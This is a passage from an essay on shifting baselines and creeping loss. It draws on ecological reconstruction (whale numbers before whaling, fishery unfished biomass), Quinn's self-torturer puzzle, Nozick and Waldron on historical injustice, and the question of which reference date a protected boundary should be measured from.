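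A study in Germany's Black Forest fits Pauly's account even less well. In *Why do people misperceive long-term environmental change?*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues asked 311 people how 18 kinds of tree and bird had changed since each person turned 18, and compared 4,095 answers with forestry statistics and estimates of bird populations. Only 34% of the answers were right. In about 30%, the respondent saw no change where the records showed one, which the paper calls "change blindness". In another 27%, by the paper's count, the respondent noticed a change but misjudged its size or direction, which it classes as a shifted baseline. The respondent's age made very little difference.

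People in the Black Forest study also judged declines more accurately than increases. Their typical mistake was to overlook that a species had become more common, and when Munteanu and colleagues revised their preprint in 2025, they put this finding in the new title, *Species changes are being misperceived - especially when populations increase*. The scoring may understate people's accuracy, because it counted a tree species as increasing once its area had grown by more than 5%, a change hardly anyone out walking could notice. Each person judged only the years since turning 18, so the study tests personal amnesia but not generational amnesia.

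Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, likewise extended the idea to recovery. In Qunli New Town, a district of Harbin, China, they interviewed 42 people in depth, surveyed another 1,018 online and compared the reported conditions with measurements. Inaccurate views were linked to getting environmental information from television and other media. Contact with nature usually didn't improve understanding, though interest in local nature and longer visits went with better understanding. In the Black Forest, too, people who felt closer to nature were slightly more accurate but still more likely to be wrong than right.

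Professionals may be less prone to the syndrome than Pauly feared. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* examined 44 professionals and volunteers who manage or monitor birds, and Alleway and colleagues cite it as a case where shifting baselines had little or no influence on perceptions. However, the sample was small and came from a field with unusually good records. Comparing the surveys is also risky, because they cover different periods and use different scoring methods. Rusere, Stanley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 204 articles that compared public perceptions of climate and environmental change with instrument records, and found that inconsistent methods had made it hard to say how well the two agree.

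On this evidence, the syndrome occurs, but not everywhere, and people's age is not enough reason to assume they have it. *To Help Save Atlantic Goliath Grouper, Researchers Turn to Local Fishers* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) quotes a 24-year-old fisher in southern Mexico who had rarely seen a goliath grouper in the local lagoon but knew from others that there used to be many. The fisher did not have generational amnesia, despite having no personal memory of the fish being abundant.

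### Objections to restoring an imagined past

Alleway and colleagues want to keep the concept but object to several ways people use it. The shock of a present loss can lead people to imagine the past as better than it was. A researcher who expects only decline can also misread a recovery, because people who have never seen a species at its former numbers may call its return an invasion.

Their more serious objection is to the word "pristine". Colonisers justified taking land by describing it as untouched, or its inhabitants as primitive or destructive, although Indigenous people had often looked after it for thousands of years. A baseline set "before human influence" can erase those people from the place's history again. It may also be ecologically inaccurate if their burning, planting or hunting produced the landscape the baseline is meant to describe.

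Thurstan and Klein (2016), in *Changing perceptions*, add that an ecosystem may never have had a single undisturbed state to return to. Many ecosystems have always varied, with periods of relative stability in between. They still favour using historical data because it can show what an ecosystem is capable of supporting, which is worth knowing even if people decide against restoring it.

Because of these objections, a reconstruction should include its date, who was using the place at the time, and an allowance for natural variation. The objections don't justify using today's state by default, because it also reflects somebody's past choices. Whether to restore the past state is a separate decision. A surveyor can establish that the strip was once 100 metres wide without deciding who should own it now.

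### Reconstructing the earlier state

Short records tend to understate loss. McClenachan cites green turtle research in which every nesting population with at least 40 years of observations was below 40% of its historical size, while estimates for populations with shorter records varied widely. Cod on Canada's Scotian Shelf were at 4% of their 1850s level, a decline that surveys begun in the 1970s could not have measured.

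Anyone reconstructing a baseline should first write down what it will describe, including the species, area and years. Otherwise each source will cover something slightly different, and a disagreement about definitions will look like a disagreement about facts. They should then collect several kinds of evidence, preferably with different weaknesses.

| Evidence | What it can supply | Likely bias | A way to check it |
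|---|---|---|---|
| Logbooks and landing records | Numbers or weight caught | Lost books, illegal catches, animals that died but never reached the deck | Recalculate with the highest and lowest plausible value for each gap |
| Photographs | Species and sizes at a known place | People photograph the largest fish, often in one season | Compare the same boats, grounds and months; compare with official measurements |
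| Sediments | Relative abundance over centuries | Remains decay, and one basin may not represent a region | Compare recent layers with years of known catches |
| Undisturbed sites | What a similar place holds without the pressure | The sites may differ naturally or exchange animals | Use several sites at different distances |
| Testimony | Species and places that nobody recorded | Forgetting, long careers, a preference for good stories | Ask about fixed dates; compare with records where the two overlap |

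Sediment is the only one of these sources that regularly reaches back before fishing began. Off southern California, researchers have counted sardine and anchovy scales in the layered mud of the Santa Barbara Basin and traced both species over nearly two thousand years. Their numbers rose and fell greatly long before industrial fishing began, so any single figure for "natural" sardine abundance would be misleading.

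Comparing a disturbed site with an undisturbed one avoids relying on memories of its past condition. McClenachan cites surveys of the Line Islands in the Pacific, where top predators made up 85% of the weight of reef fish at remote, well-protected reefs but 19% at more heavily fished ones. However, a comparison site that is too close can distort the result. *Shifting baselines increase the risk of misinterpreting biodiversity trends* (2026), a study of birds and land use, reports that forest species spill over into the surrounding landscape and that results depend heavily on the choice of baseline and the placement of transects, the lines along which observers count. If forest birds visit a plantation that could not sustain them alone, counting them there overstates the number of species it can support and understates the damage.

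Testimony can be more reliable than its reputation suggests. *Six decades of fishery change inferred from fishers' recollections* (2026) reconstructs sixty years of bonefish abundance and size in South Florida from 136 fishers' memories of their most productive days. Encounters peaked in the late 1980s and 1990s and then fell by about 40%, and the trends closely matched independent tournament records. Dating each memory made the difference, because a fisher's best day in 1988 is evidence of conditions that year, while a best day "ever" also depends on how long the fisher has been fishing.

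Where two sources overlap, researchers can use the better-measured one to correct the other. At Key West, official samplers had measured one boat's ordinary catch, and those fish averaged 33 cm, against 42 cm for the trophies in the 2007 photographs. The gap confirms that the photographs overstate the size of the typical fish. Trophies from different years can still be compared with each other, but comparing a trophy from 1957 with an ordinary fish from today would be misleading.

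The final estimate should be a range, with the reasons for its width. Averaging sources that disagree can give a number that none of them supports. Suppose the map of the strip is lost, an old photograph scaled against a barn gives a width of 94 to 104 metres, and the oldest neighbour remembers 90. If the strip is now 80 metres wide, it has lost between 10 and 24 metres. Every value in the range breaks a five-metre cap, so the inspector can rule against the neighbour without settling the true width. A court that has to set compensation per metre would need to narrow the range. (A law can avoid some of this work by naming a reference date, though only if somebody recorded conditions on that date.)

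Reconstructions have changed management. Alleway and colleagues describe how historical research on snapper off eastern Australia justified new estimates of catches up to 60 years before the existing stock assessment began, and the modellers moved their starting point back. In southern Australia, research into oyster reefs that had almost vanished and been largely forgotten helped bring public money for restoration. More than 40 shellfish reef projects were due to be under way there by 2023.

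### The dispute over whale numbers before whaling

Two respectable methods of estimating how many whales lived in the North Atlantic before commercial whaling gave answers that differed by a factor of about ten. The older method starts with the number of whales alive today and works backwards, using logbooks to add the whales that hunters killed and allowing for births and natural deaths. According to Scientific American's *Genetic Analysis Revises Tally of Past Whale Populations*, this method had produced estimates of roughly 20,000 humpback whales and 30,000 to 50,000 fin whales.

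In *Whales Before Whaling in the North Atlantic*, Roman and Palumbi (2003) estimated from DNA that the North Atlantic once held about 240,000 humpbacks, 360,000 fin whales and 265,000 minke whales. Large populations keep more genetic variation than small ones, where chance removes rare variants faster. Palumbi told Stanford News that researchers can estimate how many whales there used to be if they measure the differences between individual whales and calibrate them correctly.

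The calibration is where the trouble lies. Roman and Palumbi used mitochondrial DNA, which a calf inherits only from its mother. In the simplest model its diversity is

θ = 2*N*μ

where *N* is the long-term number of breeding females and μ is the mutation rate per generation. The researcher measures θ, divides by 2μ to find *N*, and then multiplies by further factors to include males, calves and adults that don't breed. Any error in the mutation rate carries through in full. If mutations really happen twice as fast as the researcher assumes, the true population was half the estimate.

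Two other problems could raise the genetic estimate. Genetic diversity reflects a population's size over many thousands of years, so the estimate may describe an earlier period of abundance rather than the population just before whaling began. Whales that arrive from other oceans also bring new variants, and a model that treats the North Atlantic population as closed will therefore overestimate the number of whales there.

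The logbook record is also incomplete, because some books are missing, some fleets hid their catches, and some wounded whales escaped and died. To test whether these gaps could explain the difference, Tim Smith, who reviewed the historical records, replaced every uncertain value with the one that gave the most whales killed. According to an article carried by the US National Association of Science Writers, his total was only twice the initial estimate of whales killed. Even if the estimate of the original humpback population also doubled, to 40,000, the genetic estimate would still be six times as large.

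The choice of estimate could reverse a decision. Roman and Palumbi's genetic estimates for humpback and fin whales were 6 to 20 times the numbers then alive. The upper ratio implies that about 12,000 humpbacks were alive in the North Atlantic, which is 60% of the logbook estimate and 5% of the genetic one. The International Whaling Commission has a procedure for setting commercial catches, which it has never used, that permits none when a stock is below 54% of its unexploited size. Humpbacks would have been above that threshold only under the logbook estimate.

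Later genetic work narrowed the gap but did not close it. In 2013 Kristen Ruegg, Palumbi and colleagues used more genes and estimated the long-term North Atlantic humpback population at about 112,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 45,000 to 235,000. Even the lower end is slightly more than double the original logbook estimate.

Older DNA can help date a decline. For gray whales in the eastern Pacific, Scientific American's *DNA Fingers Real-Life Captain Ahabs for Precipitous Decline of Gray Whales* reports a collapse from probably more than 60,000 animals to about 9,070, around the final phase of industrial whaling. That timing suggests the cold centuries before 1850 were not the main cause. Earlier work on modern DNA had suggested a population of 76,000 to 118,000, possibly for the whole Pacific, so changing the evidence and the area covered can shift the baseline by tens of thousands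 of whales.

Averaging the genetic and logbook estimates would be a mistake because the two methods partly measure different things. The logbooks are evidence of how many whales there were just before the hunt, while DNA is evidence of the number over a much longer period. A manager who wants to know what whaling removed should give more weight to the catch records, corrected as far as possible. The genetic estimates are more relevant to how many whales the ocean could once support.

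### Static and dynamic unfished biomass

Fisheries managers face a similar choice when they assess a stock. They usually express its condition as a share of unfished biomass, or *B*₀, the weight of spawning fish that would be in the sea without fishing. If *B*₀ is 100,000 tonnes and 40,000 tonnes remain, the stock is at 40%. There are two common ways to calculate *B*₀, and the percentage depends on which one managers use.

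Static *B*₀ is a long-run average under fixed conditions. A typical model calculates it by multiplying the average number of young fish that would join an unfished stock each year by the average spawning weight each would contribute over its life. With 50 million young fish a year and 2 kg each, static *B*₀ is 100,000 tonnes.

Dynamic *B*₀ is an estimate of what the stock would weigh this year if nobody had fished it. The modeller first fits a model to catches and surveys to estimate growth, natural deaths and how good or bad each breeding year was. The modeller then reruns the model from the beginning with the same estimates but no catches. The biomass in a given year of this second run is that year's dynamic *B*₀. It is a counterfactual baseline, much like the "inaction baseline" in research on AI side effects. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission uses this approach for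 tuna, with a limit at 20% of the average unfished biomass over a recent ten-year period.

Suppose managers want to keep a stock at or above 40%, and static *B*₀ is 100,000 tonnes.

| What has happened | Stock now (tonnes) | Dynamic *B*₀ (tonnes) | Share of static *B*₀ | Share of dynamic *B*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer water has halved what the sea can support | 30,000 | 50,000 | 30% | 60% |
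| Several excellent breeding years have hidden heavy fishing | 50,000 | 160,000 | 50% | 31% |
| The environment has deteriorated for decades | 12,000 | 20,000 | 12% | 60% |
| Fishing has reduced breeding, but the model blames the sea | 30,000 | 50,000 (should be 100,000) | 30% | 60% (should be 30%) |

The static figure misleads in the first two situations. After the water has warmed, it makes fishing look responsible for the whole fall from 100,000 to 30,000 tonnes, when fishing accounts for only 20,000 tonnes of it, the difference between 50,000 and 30,000. Closing the fishery would bring the stock back to 50,000 tonnes at most unless the water cooled. After the run of excellent years, the static figure makes a heavily fished stock look healthy, and managers may not discover the problem until breeding returns to normal.

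In the third situation, the dynamic figure makes the stock look safer than it is. It stays at 60% while the stock falls to 12,000 tonnes, because the baseline falls too. The figure correctly shows the effect of fishing, but a population that small may be unable to survive a bad year or feed the seals and seabirds that depend on it, whatever caused the decline. Managers who use dynamic *B*₀ therefore also need a minimum in tonnes that doesn't change with the environment.

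The fourth situation is harder to detect because its reported numbers are identical to those in the first. Fewer spawning adults can mean fewer young fish, and a trawl can damage the seabed where the young grow up. The model includes an assumption about how strongly the number of young depends on the number of adults. If the assumed link is too weak, the model counts years of poor breeding as chance variation and repeats them in the run without fishing. The baseline then includes the damage from fishing, so the comparison no longer shows it.

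Both figures also depend on where the records begin. If a model starts in 1980, after a century of heavy fishing, and treats the breeding of the 1980s as normal, static *B*₀ may be far too low. A dynamic run that starts with the depleted stock of 1980 also gives a baseline that is too low at first, because the simulated stock needs years to rebuild even without fishing. Older catch records, like those for Australian snapper, can correct both errors.

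Managers can calculate the two percentages from the same model, and a large gap between them is a reason to investigate before changing the catch limit. An area closed to fishing can help distinguish the first situation from the fourth. If young fish are becoming scarce there too, the environment is a plausible cause. If they remain plentiful, fishing is the more likely cause, though larvae drifting between the closed and open areas can make the comparison less reliable.

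## Deciding whether a protected boundary should be anchored to the past

Anchoring a boundary to the past means judging the present against a stated earlier state until the people entitled to change that reference point openly do so. Finding out where a boundary first stood does not establish that anyone should still measure from there. Defenders of anchoring argue that nothing else limits the total loss, that a drifting reference point rewards the encroacher, and that other people can check a recorded past. The first argument is probably the most common, but it supports any fixed reference point, not only one in the past.

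### Limiting the total loss

Set out in full, the argument about the total is:

1. A rule that compares each step only with the one before can allow any total.
2. What people want to protect depends on the total.
3. Only a reference point that stays still registers the total.
4. A rule that protects what people want must therefore use a reference point that stays still.

The opening premise is right that 40 moves of 0.9 metres take 36 metres, but a fixed reference point isn't the only way to limit the total. If the allowance halves after every move, from one metre to 50 centimetres, then 25, and so on, the neighbour can never take as much as two metres, even though the inspector always measures from the latest line. A cap on summed movement also works without the survey. Both rules still depend on information from the start, because the log has to include the first move and the halving rule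 fails if a new inspector resets the allowance to one metre. A safer version of the premise is that something has to carry information forward from the start.

The conclusion also doesn't show that the line should be a historical one, so anyone who wants that needs a further reason. A rule that the strip must never be narrower than 60 metres would limit total encroachment just as firmly, even if someone chose 60 metres because the nesting birds need it and the strip had never been that width.

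### Quinn's self-torturer

Creeping loss can happen without careless inspectors or greedy neighbours. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes one careful person who receives all the benefits, bears all the harm and still has the same problem of gradual loss.

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, a man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the steps between them are too small for him to feel. At the start of each week he may try out and compare settings, and then the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays there or advances by one setting and receives $10,000 for advancing. He can never move back to a lower setting permanently. If he advances every week, he reaches the top in a little over 19 years with $10 million. By then he is in such pain that he would gladly give up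 the money to return to 0.

He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, because it feels the same and pays $10,000. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. But he also prefers 0 to 1,000. None of these preferences looks strange by itself, but together they form what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a preference loop. The loop breaks the rule of transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* to prefer *x* to *z*. Standard decision theory counts such preferences as irrational, partly because a trader could take the man round the loop repeatedly, charging him a little for each exchange.

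Quinn did not think the self-torturer lacked willpower. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* quotes the line "No inability stands in his way". Quinn also did not think it helped to tell him to acquire better preferences, since the question was how he should act on the ones he has. Another difficulty is that no test could identify a first setting that he ranks below 0.

The weekly trial lets the man feel setting 0 again, whereas an old fisher can't revisit the sea of 1950. His case is more troubling because he has a perfect record of the original state and still ends in agony if he decides by comparing each setting only with the next. A good archive therefore won't protect a boundary unless the decision rule refers to the archive.

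### Keeping to a plan

Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and then keep to it. He could find one by comparing only settings that are far enough apart to feel different, say every hundredth. If he prefers setting 200 with $2 million to both 100 with $1 million and 300 with $3 million, he plans to stop at 200. When he gets there, 201 will look better. Quinn held that he should still keep to a reasonable plan if, when he made it, he correctly foresaw everything that happened later, including that temptation. This departs from the usual view of practical reason, on which nobody should pass up something they would prefer, all things considered.

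Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), object to solutions of this kind. They address versions by the philosophers Michael Bratman and Duncan MacIntosh, but the objection applies equally to Quinn's. Suppose a woman plans to stop at setting 25 but, when she reaches it, takes one more payment and stops at 26. She finds 26 acceptable and prefers it to 25, so it is hard to say what she did wrong. Bratman answers that once she abandons the plan, she can expect to continue to the top setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason for a rational person to expect that, because she knows the top setting is unacceptable and can stop before it.

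Their own solution begins with what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. The writer has to work often enough to finish, but can take any particular afternoon off. A life fairly free of pain is also a vague project, so the self-torturer must stop before she ruins it, though she may stop at any of many settings. If she goes too far, the whole pattern is irrational even though no single step was. Tenenbaum and Raffman also hold that someone who gets only one such offer may take the money and probably should. Tenenbaum later generalized the point against plans in *Rational Powers in Action III*, arguing that any special duties to keep one's intentions are either spurious or follow from ordinary means-end reasoning.

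Some defenders of standard theory deny the puzzle's premise that every next step is better. Budolfson (2024) sets out their case in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. Each extra $10,000 is worth less to a richer man, while each extra unit of pain is at least as bad as the last. At some setting, then, the next payment is no longer worth the pain, even if nobody can feel which setting that is. Economists likewise expect that beyond some level, more pollution does a society net harm. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, also defends standard theory, arguing that Tenenbaum and Raffman's case for revising it fails even for the self-torturer. Much depends on whether the puzzle is only an instance of the sorites, the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. The strongest objection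 to standard theory involves a man who will only ever get one offer. If the next payment stops being worth the pain at setting 400 and he starts there, standard theory implies that he should refuse $10,000 to avoid a difference he cannot feel.

Budolfson doubts that plans are much use in practice. Nobody at setting 0 knows what it is like to live for years with that pain or that much money, or can therefore choose a good stopping point in advance. Budolfson advises continuing until you can tell that you have passed the best point, and then stopping.

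That advice suits someone who notices damage quickly, but it is risky for the strip of land. If the birds need ten years to dwindle after losing their habitat, a neighbour who takes 0.9 metres a year will have taken another nine metres by the time the loss shows. Tenenbaum and Raffman's freedom to stop anywhere acceptable also relies on one person caring about both the money and the pain. With the fence, the neighbour gets the land and the owner bears the loss. The inspector retires after fifteen years, and each new inspector can correctly say that one more metre will not be the one that ruins the strip. A public body therefore has a reason, which a single rational person may not have, to fix a limit in advance.

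If nobody fixed a limit at the outset, White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, offers a possible solution. White judges the self-torturer's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted any. A court could similarly hold a neighbour to a limit that both sides would reasonably have accepted at the start.

Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a variant in which the man forgets each earlier stage, thinks his pain comes from an accident and expects no further offers. He ends in the same agony, but they don't consider him irrational. Young fishers who never learned what the sea once held are in roughly his position, so keeping records affects who is to blame as well as what people know.

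In the other variant, each cigarette does no lasting damage but carries a small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Each choice is then the same as the last, and nothing accumulates for the smoker to notice. A fixed reference point doesn't help if it records only the current state. Suppose every move of the fence carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing the riverbank. The chance of a collapse over 1,000 moves is about 63%, but until it happens the bank matches the original survey exactly, so the inspector would have to count the risks taken since the start.

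### Rewarding the encroacher

If the reference point drifts, land that a neighbour has taken and held for long enough becomes part of the baseline, and inspectors stop counting it as encroachment. A neighbour who knows this has a reason, beyond the value of the land, to take some and wait.

The moving average from the earlier example shows how large the incentive can be. A neighbour who took ten metres overnight set off seven alarms before the reference line caught up. If each alarm brings a fine of $1,000 and the land is worth $20,000, the neighbour pays $7,000 and keeps the land. With a fixed line, the fines would continue until the neighbour gave the land back.

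This objection does not apply to every reference point that moves. If the line moves only when the owner agrees, the neighbour gains nothing by waiting. Fixed lines can also create bad incentives. If a council announces in June that it will survey the strip in January and protect whatever boundary it finds, the neighbour has six months to move the fence. A date already in the past removes that incentive, because nobody can go back and take land before it. This is a reason to prefer a past state to some other fixed standard. The reason is weaker if people expect every new council to choose a more recent date, because the protected boundary would then still drift.

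### Letting other people check

A rule between parties who distrust each other should use the recorded past, the argument goes, because neither side has to take it on trust. Anyone can examine a dated survey in a public registry, whereas a counterfactual baseline comes from a model whose assumptions one side usually chose.

This is a good argument against counterfactuals but a weaker one against the latest state, which is easier to check than any archive because the inspector only has to look at the post holes. But the neighbour controls the latest state and can change the reference point by digging new holes, whereas he can't alter a copy of the survey kept in another town.

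The argument also assumes that a record exists and that it covers what the boundary is meant to protect. When scientists' estimates of whale numbers before whaling differ by a factor of ten, they have no agreed baseline to check against. A map may establish the width of the strip to the centimetre without recording the orchids that grew there.

### Nozick's historical theory

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* gives a principled reason for looking to the past. Nozick held that whether people are entitled to what they have depends on how they got it. Under his first two principles, people are entitled to a holding if they took something unowned in the right way or received it through a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. A third principle, rectification, deals with holdings that came about unjustly.

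Suppose two strips of land were each 100 metres wide and are now 60. One owner sold 40 metres at a fair price, and a neighbour took 40 metres from the other. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by examining only the present, however thoroughly. If only the second owner has a complaint, a measure of encroachment has to refer to the past.

The theory does, however, let boundaries move when owners freely transfer what is justly theirs. In Nozick's best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick argued that if the money was justly theirs and they gave it freely, Chamberlain is entitled to it, and a state that insisted on the earlier distribution would have to keep interfering with people's choices. On this view a boundary is anchored to valid title, so a valid sale moves it but theft doesn't, however long the thief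 holds the land.

Nozick's theory is less useful for ecosystems, which hold no title to anything. It also requires a just original acquisition, and few land titles go back to one. Nozick thought rectification should use the best estimate of what would have happened without the injustice, rather than simply restore the earlier state, so even his historical theory needs a counterfactual.

### Waldron's objection

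Jeremy Waldron's *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) argues that an old wrong does not settle who should have what today. Harrison's *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (2021) explains that Waldron was concerned with land that white settlers took from Indigenous peoples, particularly the Maori in New Zealand.

Part of Waldron's attack concerns the estimate Nozick relied on, of what would have happened without the injustice. If settlers had not seized a piece of Maori land in the 1860s, its owners might have kept it, or sold it fairly to an honest settler whose heirs might have lost it at poker. The outcome depends on free choices that nobody actually made, and Waldron doubted that there is a fact about those choices for a court to discover.

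The better-known part is the supersession thesis, that a holding which was unjust when someone took it may later become just, because what people are entitled to depends on circumstances, and circumstances change. Waldron imagined several groups on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. While there is enough water for everyone, each group may keep the others out. Then every waterhole but one dries up, and its owners must share it, although they acquired it justly. Suppose another group had forced its way in out of greed before the drought. That was unjust then, but after the drought justice requires that the intruders be allowed to drink there.

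Nozick could hardly reject the waterhole case, because he wrote that the owner of the only waterhole left in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. The replies concern how far the case extends. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that unjustly produced distributions of property can become just in limited circumstances, and that the colonisation of Australia may not meet the conditions. Population growth somewhere in the world is not enough to establish that a particular farm has to stay with the family that took it.

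Harrison distinguishes restitution, which returns the thing, from reparation, which repairs the wrong. Changed circumstances may defeat a claim to restitution without affecting a claim to reparation. If a flood leaves the neighbour with nowhere else to live, perhaps the neighbour should keep the 40 metres. The neighbour would still owe the owner for taking them, and nobody can calculate how much without knowing where the original line was. Supersession may also be temporary. If the other waterholes fill again, the original owners' right to keep others out may return, and the group will need to know whose waterhole it was.

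Waldron also considered whether supersession would encourage people to seize land and hold on to it, and answered that a change in circumstances supersedes the claim, not the passing of time. This answer mostly works, but it is weaker where the encroacher can cause the change, for example by settling thousands of people on the land. Another of Waldron's arguments is more vulnerable to the objection. The longer people live without something, the less plausible it is that their lives are still built around it, so their claim may fade. Under this argument time does matter, and an encroacher benefits from waiting.

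### Worse off than before, or than otherwise

The problem of what would have happened also arises in the philosophy of harm. On a temporal account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before; on a counterfactual account, if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. A fixed past state fits the temporal account, and a counterfactual baseline fits the counterfactual one. In the table, the number of nesting pairs of birds measures how well the owner's strip is doing.

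| What the neighbour does | Pairs before | Pairs now | Pairs otherwise | Change since before | Change against otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digs a drain that stops the strip recovering | 40 | 40 | 60 | None | 20 lost |
| Treats a disease that is killing the birds | 40 | 25 | 10 | 15 lost | 15 gained |
| Ploughs a meadow that someone else would have ploughed the next day | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 lost | None |
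| Drops a plan to put up free nest boxes | 40 | 40 | 50 | None | 10 lost |

The temporal account handles the drain and disease cases badly. It overlooks a recovery that the neighbour prevented, and it treats a rescuer as someone who did harm. A defender can reasonably reply that the treatment isn't a harm because it did not cause the fall from 40 pairs to 25. But separating the neighbour's effects from the disease's again raises the question of what would have happened otherwise.

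The counterfactual account gives a poor answer in the meadow case. If two neighbours are both ready to plough the meadow, each can say that the birds would have lost it anyway. This excuse is common in creeping encroachment, because another farmer, company or government is often ready to take the next metre. One repair is to ask what would have happened if neither had ploughed, but then someone has to decide whose actions to exclude. In the nest box case, the account also treats failing to give a gift as a harm, which it usually is not. To avoid this, one has to compare the current situation with what the owner was entitled to expect, and that requires a theory of entitlement such as Nozick's.

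Both accounts have trouble with old injustices because of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If settlers had not driven a family off its land in 1860, its members would have met and married different people, and today's descendants would not exist. The descendants are therefore not worse off than they would have been, and they never had an earlier, better state to lose. They can still have a claim if they inherit it, or if each year's refusal to return the land is a new wrong against people who already exist, but both answers require a record of whose land it was.

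In a dispute over a protected boundary, a line fixed at a known date is normally enough to show that the neighbour crossed it, even if working out what the neighbour owes requires estimating what would have happened without the crossing.

### Arbitrary dates and unjust starting points

Anyone who accepts the case for a past reference point still has to choose a date. The strip may have been 100 metres wide in 1950, 97 in 1975 and 92 in 1990. Whichever date the council picks will favour somebody, and those who lose out can fairly ask why it chose that year.

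The choice of reference date often makes no difference to the verdict. If the strip is now 60 metres wide, it has lost between 32 and 40 metres, which exceeds a five-metre cap whichever date is used. If it is now 90 metres wide, the loss is 10, 7 or 2 metres, so whether it exceeds the cap depends on the date, and the choice needs a justification. The best reference is probably the last line that both sides accepted or, failing that, the first one that someone reliably recorded before the dispute began. Legislatures sometimes make the choice by statute.

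An arbitrary choice within a range can also be useful. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, MacIntosh advises the self-torturer to pick a stopping point at random inside a roughly bounded safe region. Stopping at setting 25 is no better than stopping at 26, but having a limit somewhere in the region is much better than having none. The same is true of reference dates, provided that every date in the range is defensible.

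A more serious objection is that the starting point may be unjust. Suppose the owner's grandfather took 30 of the 100 metres from the neighbour's family the year before the survey. Anchoring to the survey then protects stolen land, and the neighbour who pushes the fence back looks like the encroacher. An ecological baseline can be unjust in a similar way if it treats the land as empty before colonisation.

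Where the evidence allows, the obvious remedy is to anchor the boundary to an earlier date. Where it doesn't, the parties can use the survey to forbid further taking by either side while leaving older claims open. This will not satisfy people who have waited for generations, but a drifting line is unlikely to serve them better. When the line can drift, the land goes to whoever pushes hardest, and people who have already lost most of their land are seldom able to do that.

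### Moving the anchor by consent

Owners also change their boundaries willingly, and a reference point that ignored those changes would bind living people to an old map. The usual reply is to reset the reference point when owners consent to a change, as in a sale. This fits Nozick's theory and largely answers the complaint that anchoring lets the dead rule the living.

The self-torturer freely consents to all 1,000 steps after trying the settings for himself, yet at the end he would give everything to undo them. If each consent moved his reference point to the new setting, no rule based on that point would ever detect the accumulated harm. Tenenbaum and Raffman distinguish between an isolated offer and a series. On that distinction, agreeing to give up one metre is a reason to concede that metre, but not to leave it out of the total when the next request arrives.

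Consent should move the anchor only if the owner has considered the total encroachment. Before agreeing, the owner should see the original line, all the changes since and the further changes that are likely, and should be able to refuse without losing anything already held. Otherwise the original owner's grandson, who thinks a protected strip was always 70 metres wide, may agree to 65 and believe he is giving up only a little. The old line should stay on file after the anchor moves.

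Some boundaries have no single owner who can agree to move them. Today's residents can accept a smaller forest for themselves, but they can't consent for people who are not yet born. A supermajority vote, a waiting period or the approval of an independent trustee can make such a decision slower and more careful, but none of these is a form of consent by future residents.

### Which moment's boundary counts

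In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), Andrew Critch treats the boundaries of living systems as a concept missing from game theory. He uses "boundary" to mean something like a membrane, a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as skin, a fence around a family's yard or a national border.

Critch mainly uses boundaries in bargaining theory. The standard solutions need a disagreement point, the outcome each side falls back on if talks fail. In practice that outcome is not constant, because one side can threaten or punish the other over what happens in the talks. It becomes stable only if something protects it, such as a home that each person can walk away to. To find a stable disagreement point, Critch asks "what protections already exist, going into the negotiation?" A strong physical boundary may provide protection. If there isn't one, a social convention may protect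 the boundary. Without either, the parties might still have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on.

The moment chosen as the starting point greatly affects the result. Suppose the neighbour has already taken 40 of the 100 metres, and ending the dispute would bring the two sides a combined gain worth ten metres of land. If they can compensate each other in money, the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula, gives each side its fallback plus half the gain. If today's fence sets the fallbacks, the owner gets the equivalent of 65 metres and the neighbour 45. If the original survey sets them, the owner gets 105 and the neighbour 5. The choice of starting point therefore shifts the equivalent of 40 metres between them, four times the gain they are bargaining over.

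Critch does not say which of these starting points is right. The phrase "already exist" suggests the boundary in force just before the talks, which would make earlier encroachment part of the starting point. But a social convention could still protect the old line after the fence has moved, so the wording doesn't settle the matter. Critch wants a theory in which boundaries can flex over time, whereas Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames, a mathematical model of agents, assumes a fixed boundary. Critch also observes that wars often begin with the violation of an existing boundary and end with new ones, but gives no rule for when a new boundary replaces the old as the reference point. The series plan in *«Boundaries» Sequence* covers game theory, effective altruism, AI alignment and existential risk, but does not list this question.

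Vladimir Nesov's comment on Critch's essay comes closer to an answer. Nesov suggests that when a bargain would violate someone's boundary, the conflict escalates, and the parties may then consider another bargain based on tighter, less comfortable boundaries. This is a plausible description of how conflicts go. But if it were used as a rule for deciding what each side may claim, the reference point would drift, and the side more willing to escalate would benefit.

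Critch's question about what the parties would have agreed to beforehand could support an earlier anchor, although Critch does not use it that way. People who did not know whether they would own the strip or the farm next to it would have little reason to accept a rule that let the fence keep moving inward indefinitely.

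## Setting a reference date in law

A council that wants to protect the strip by ordinance has to choose a reference date, and it needs a record of the strip on that date and a limit on total further loss. It also has to deal with a neighbour who moves the fence before that date, and decide who may change the line later and how. Legislatures and treaty-makers have faced these choices for endangered fish, clean air, building land and the sea. A gap in one part of the design can make the other parts ineffective.

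### Existing harm under the US Endangered Species Act

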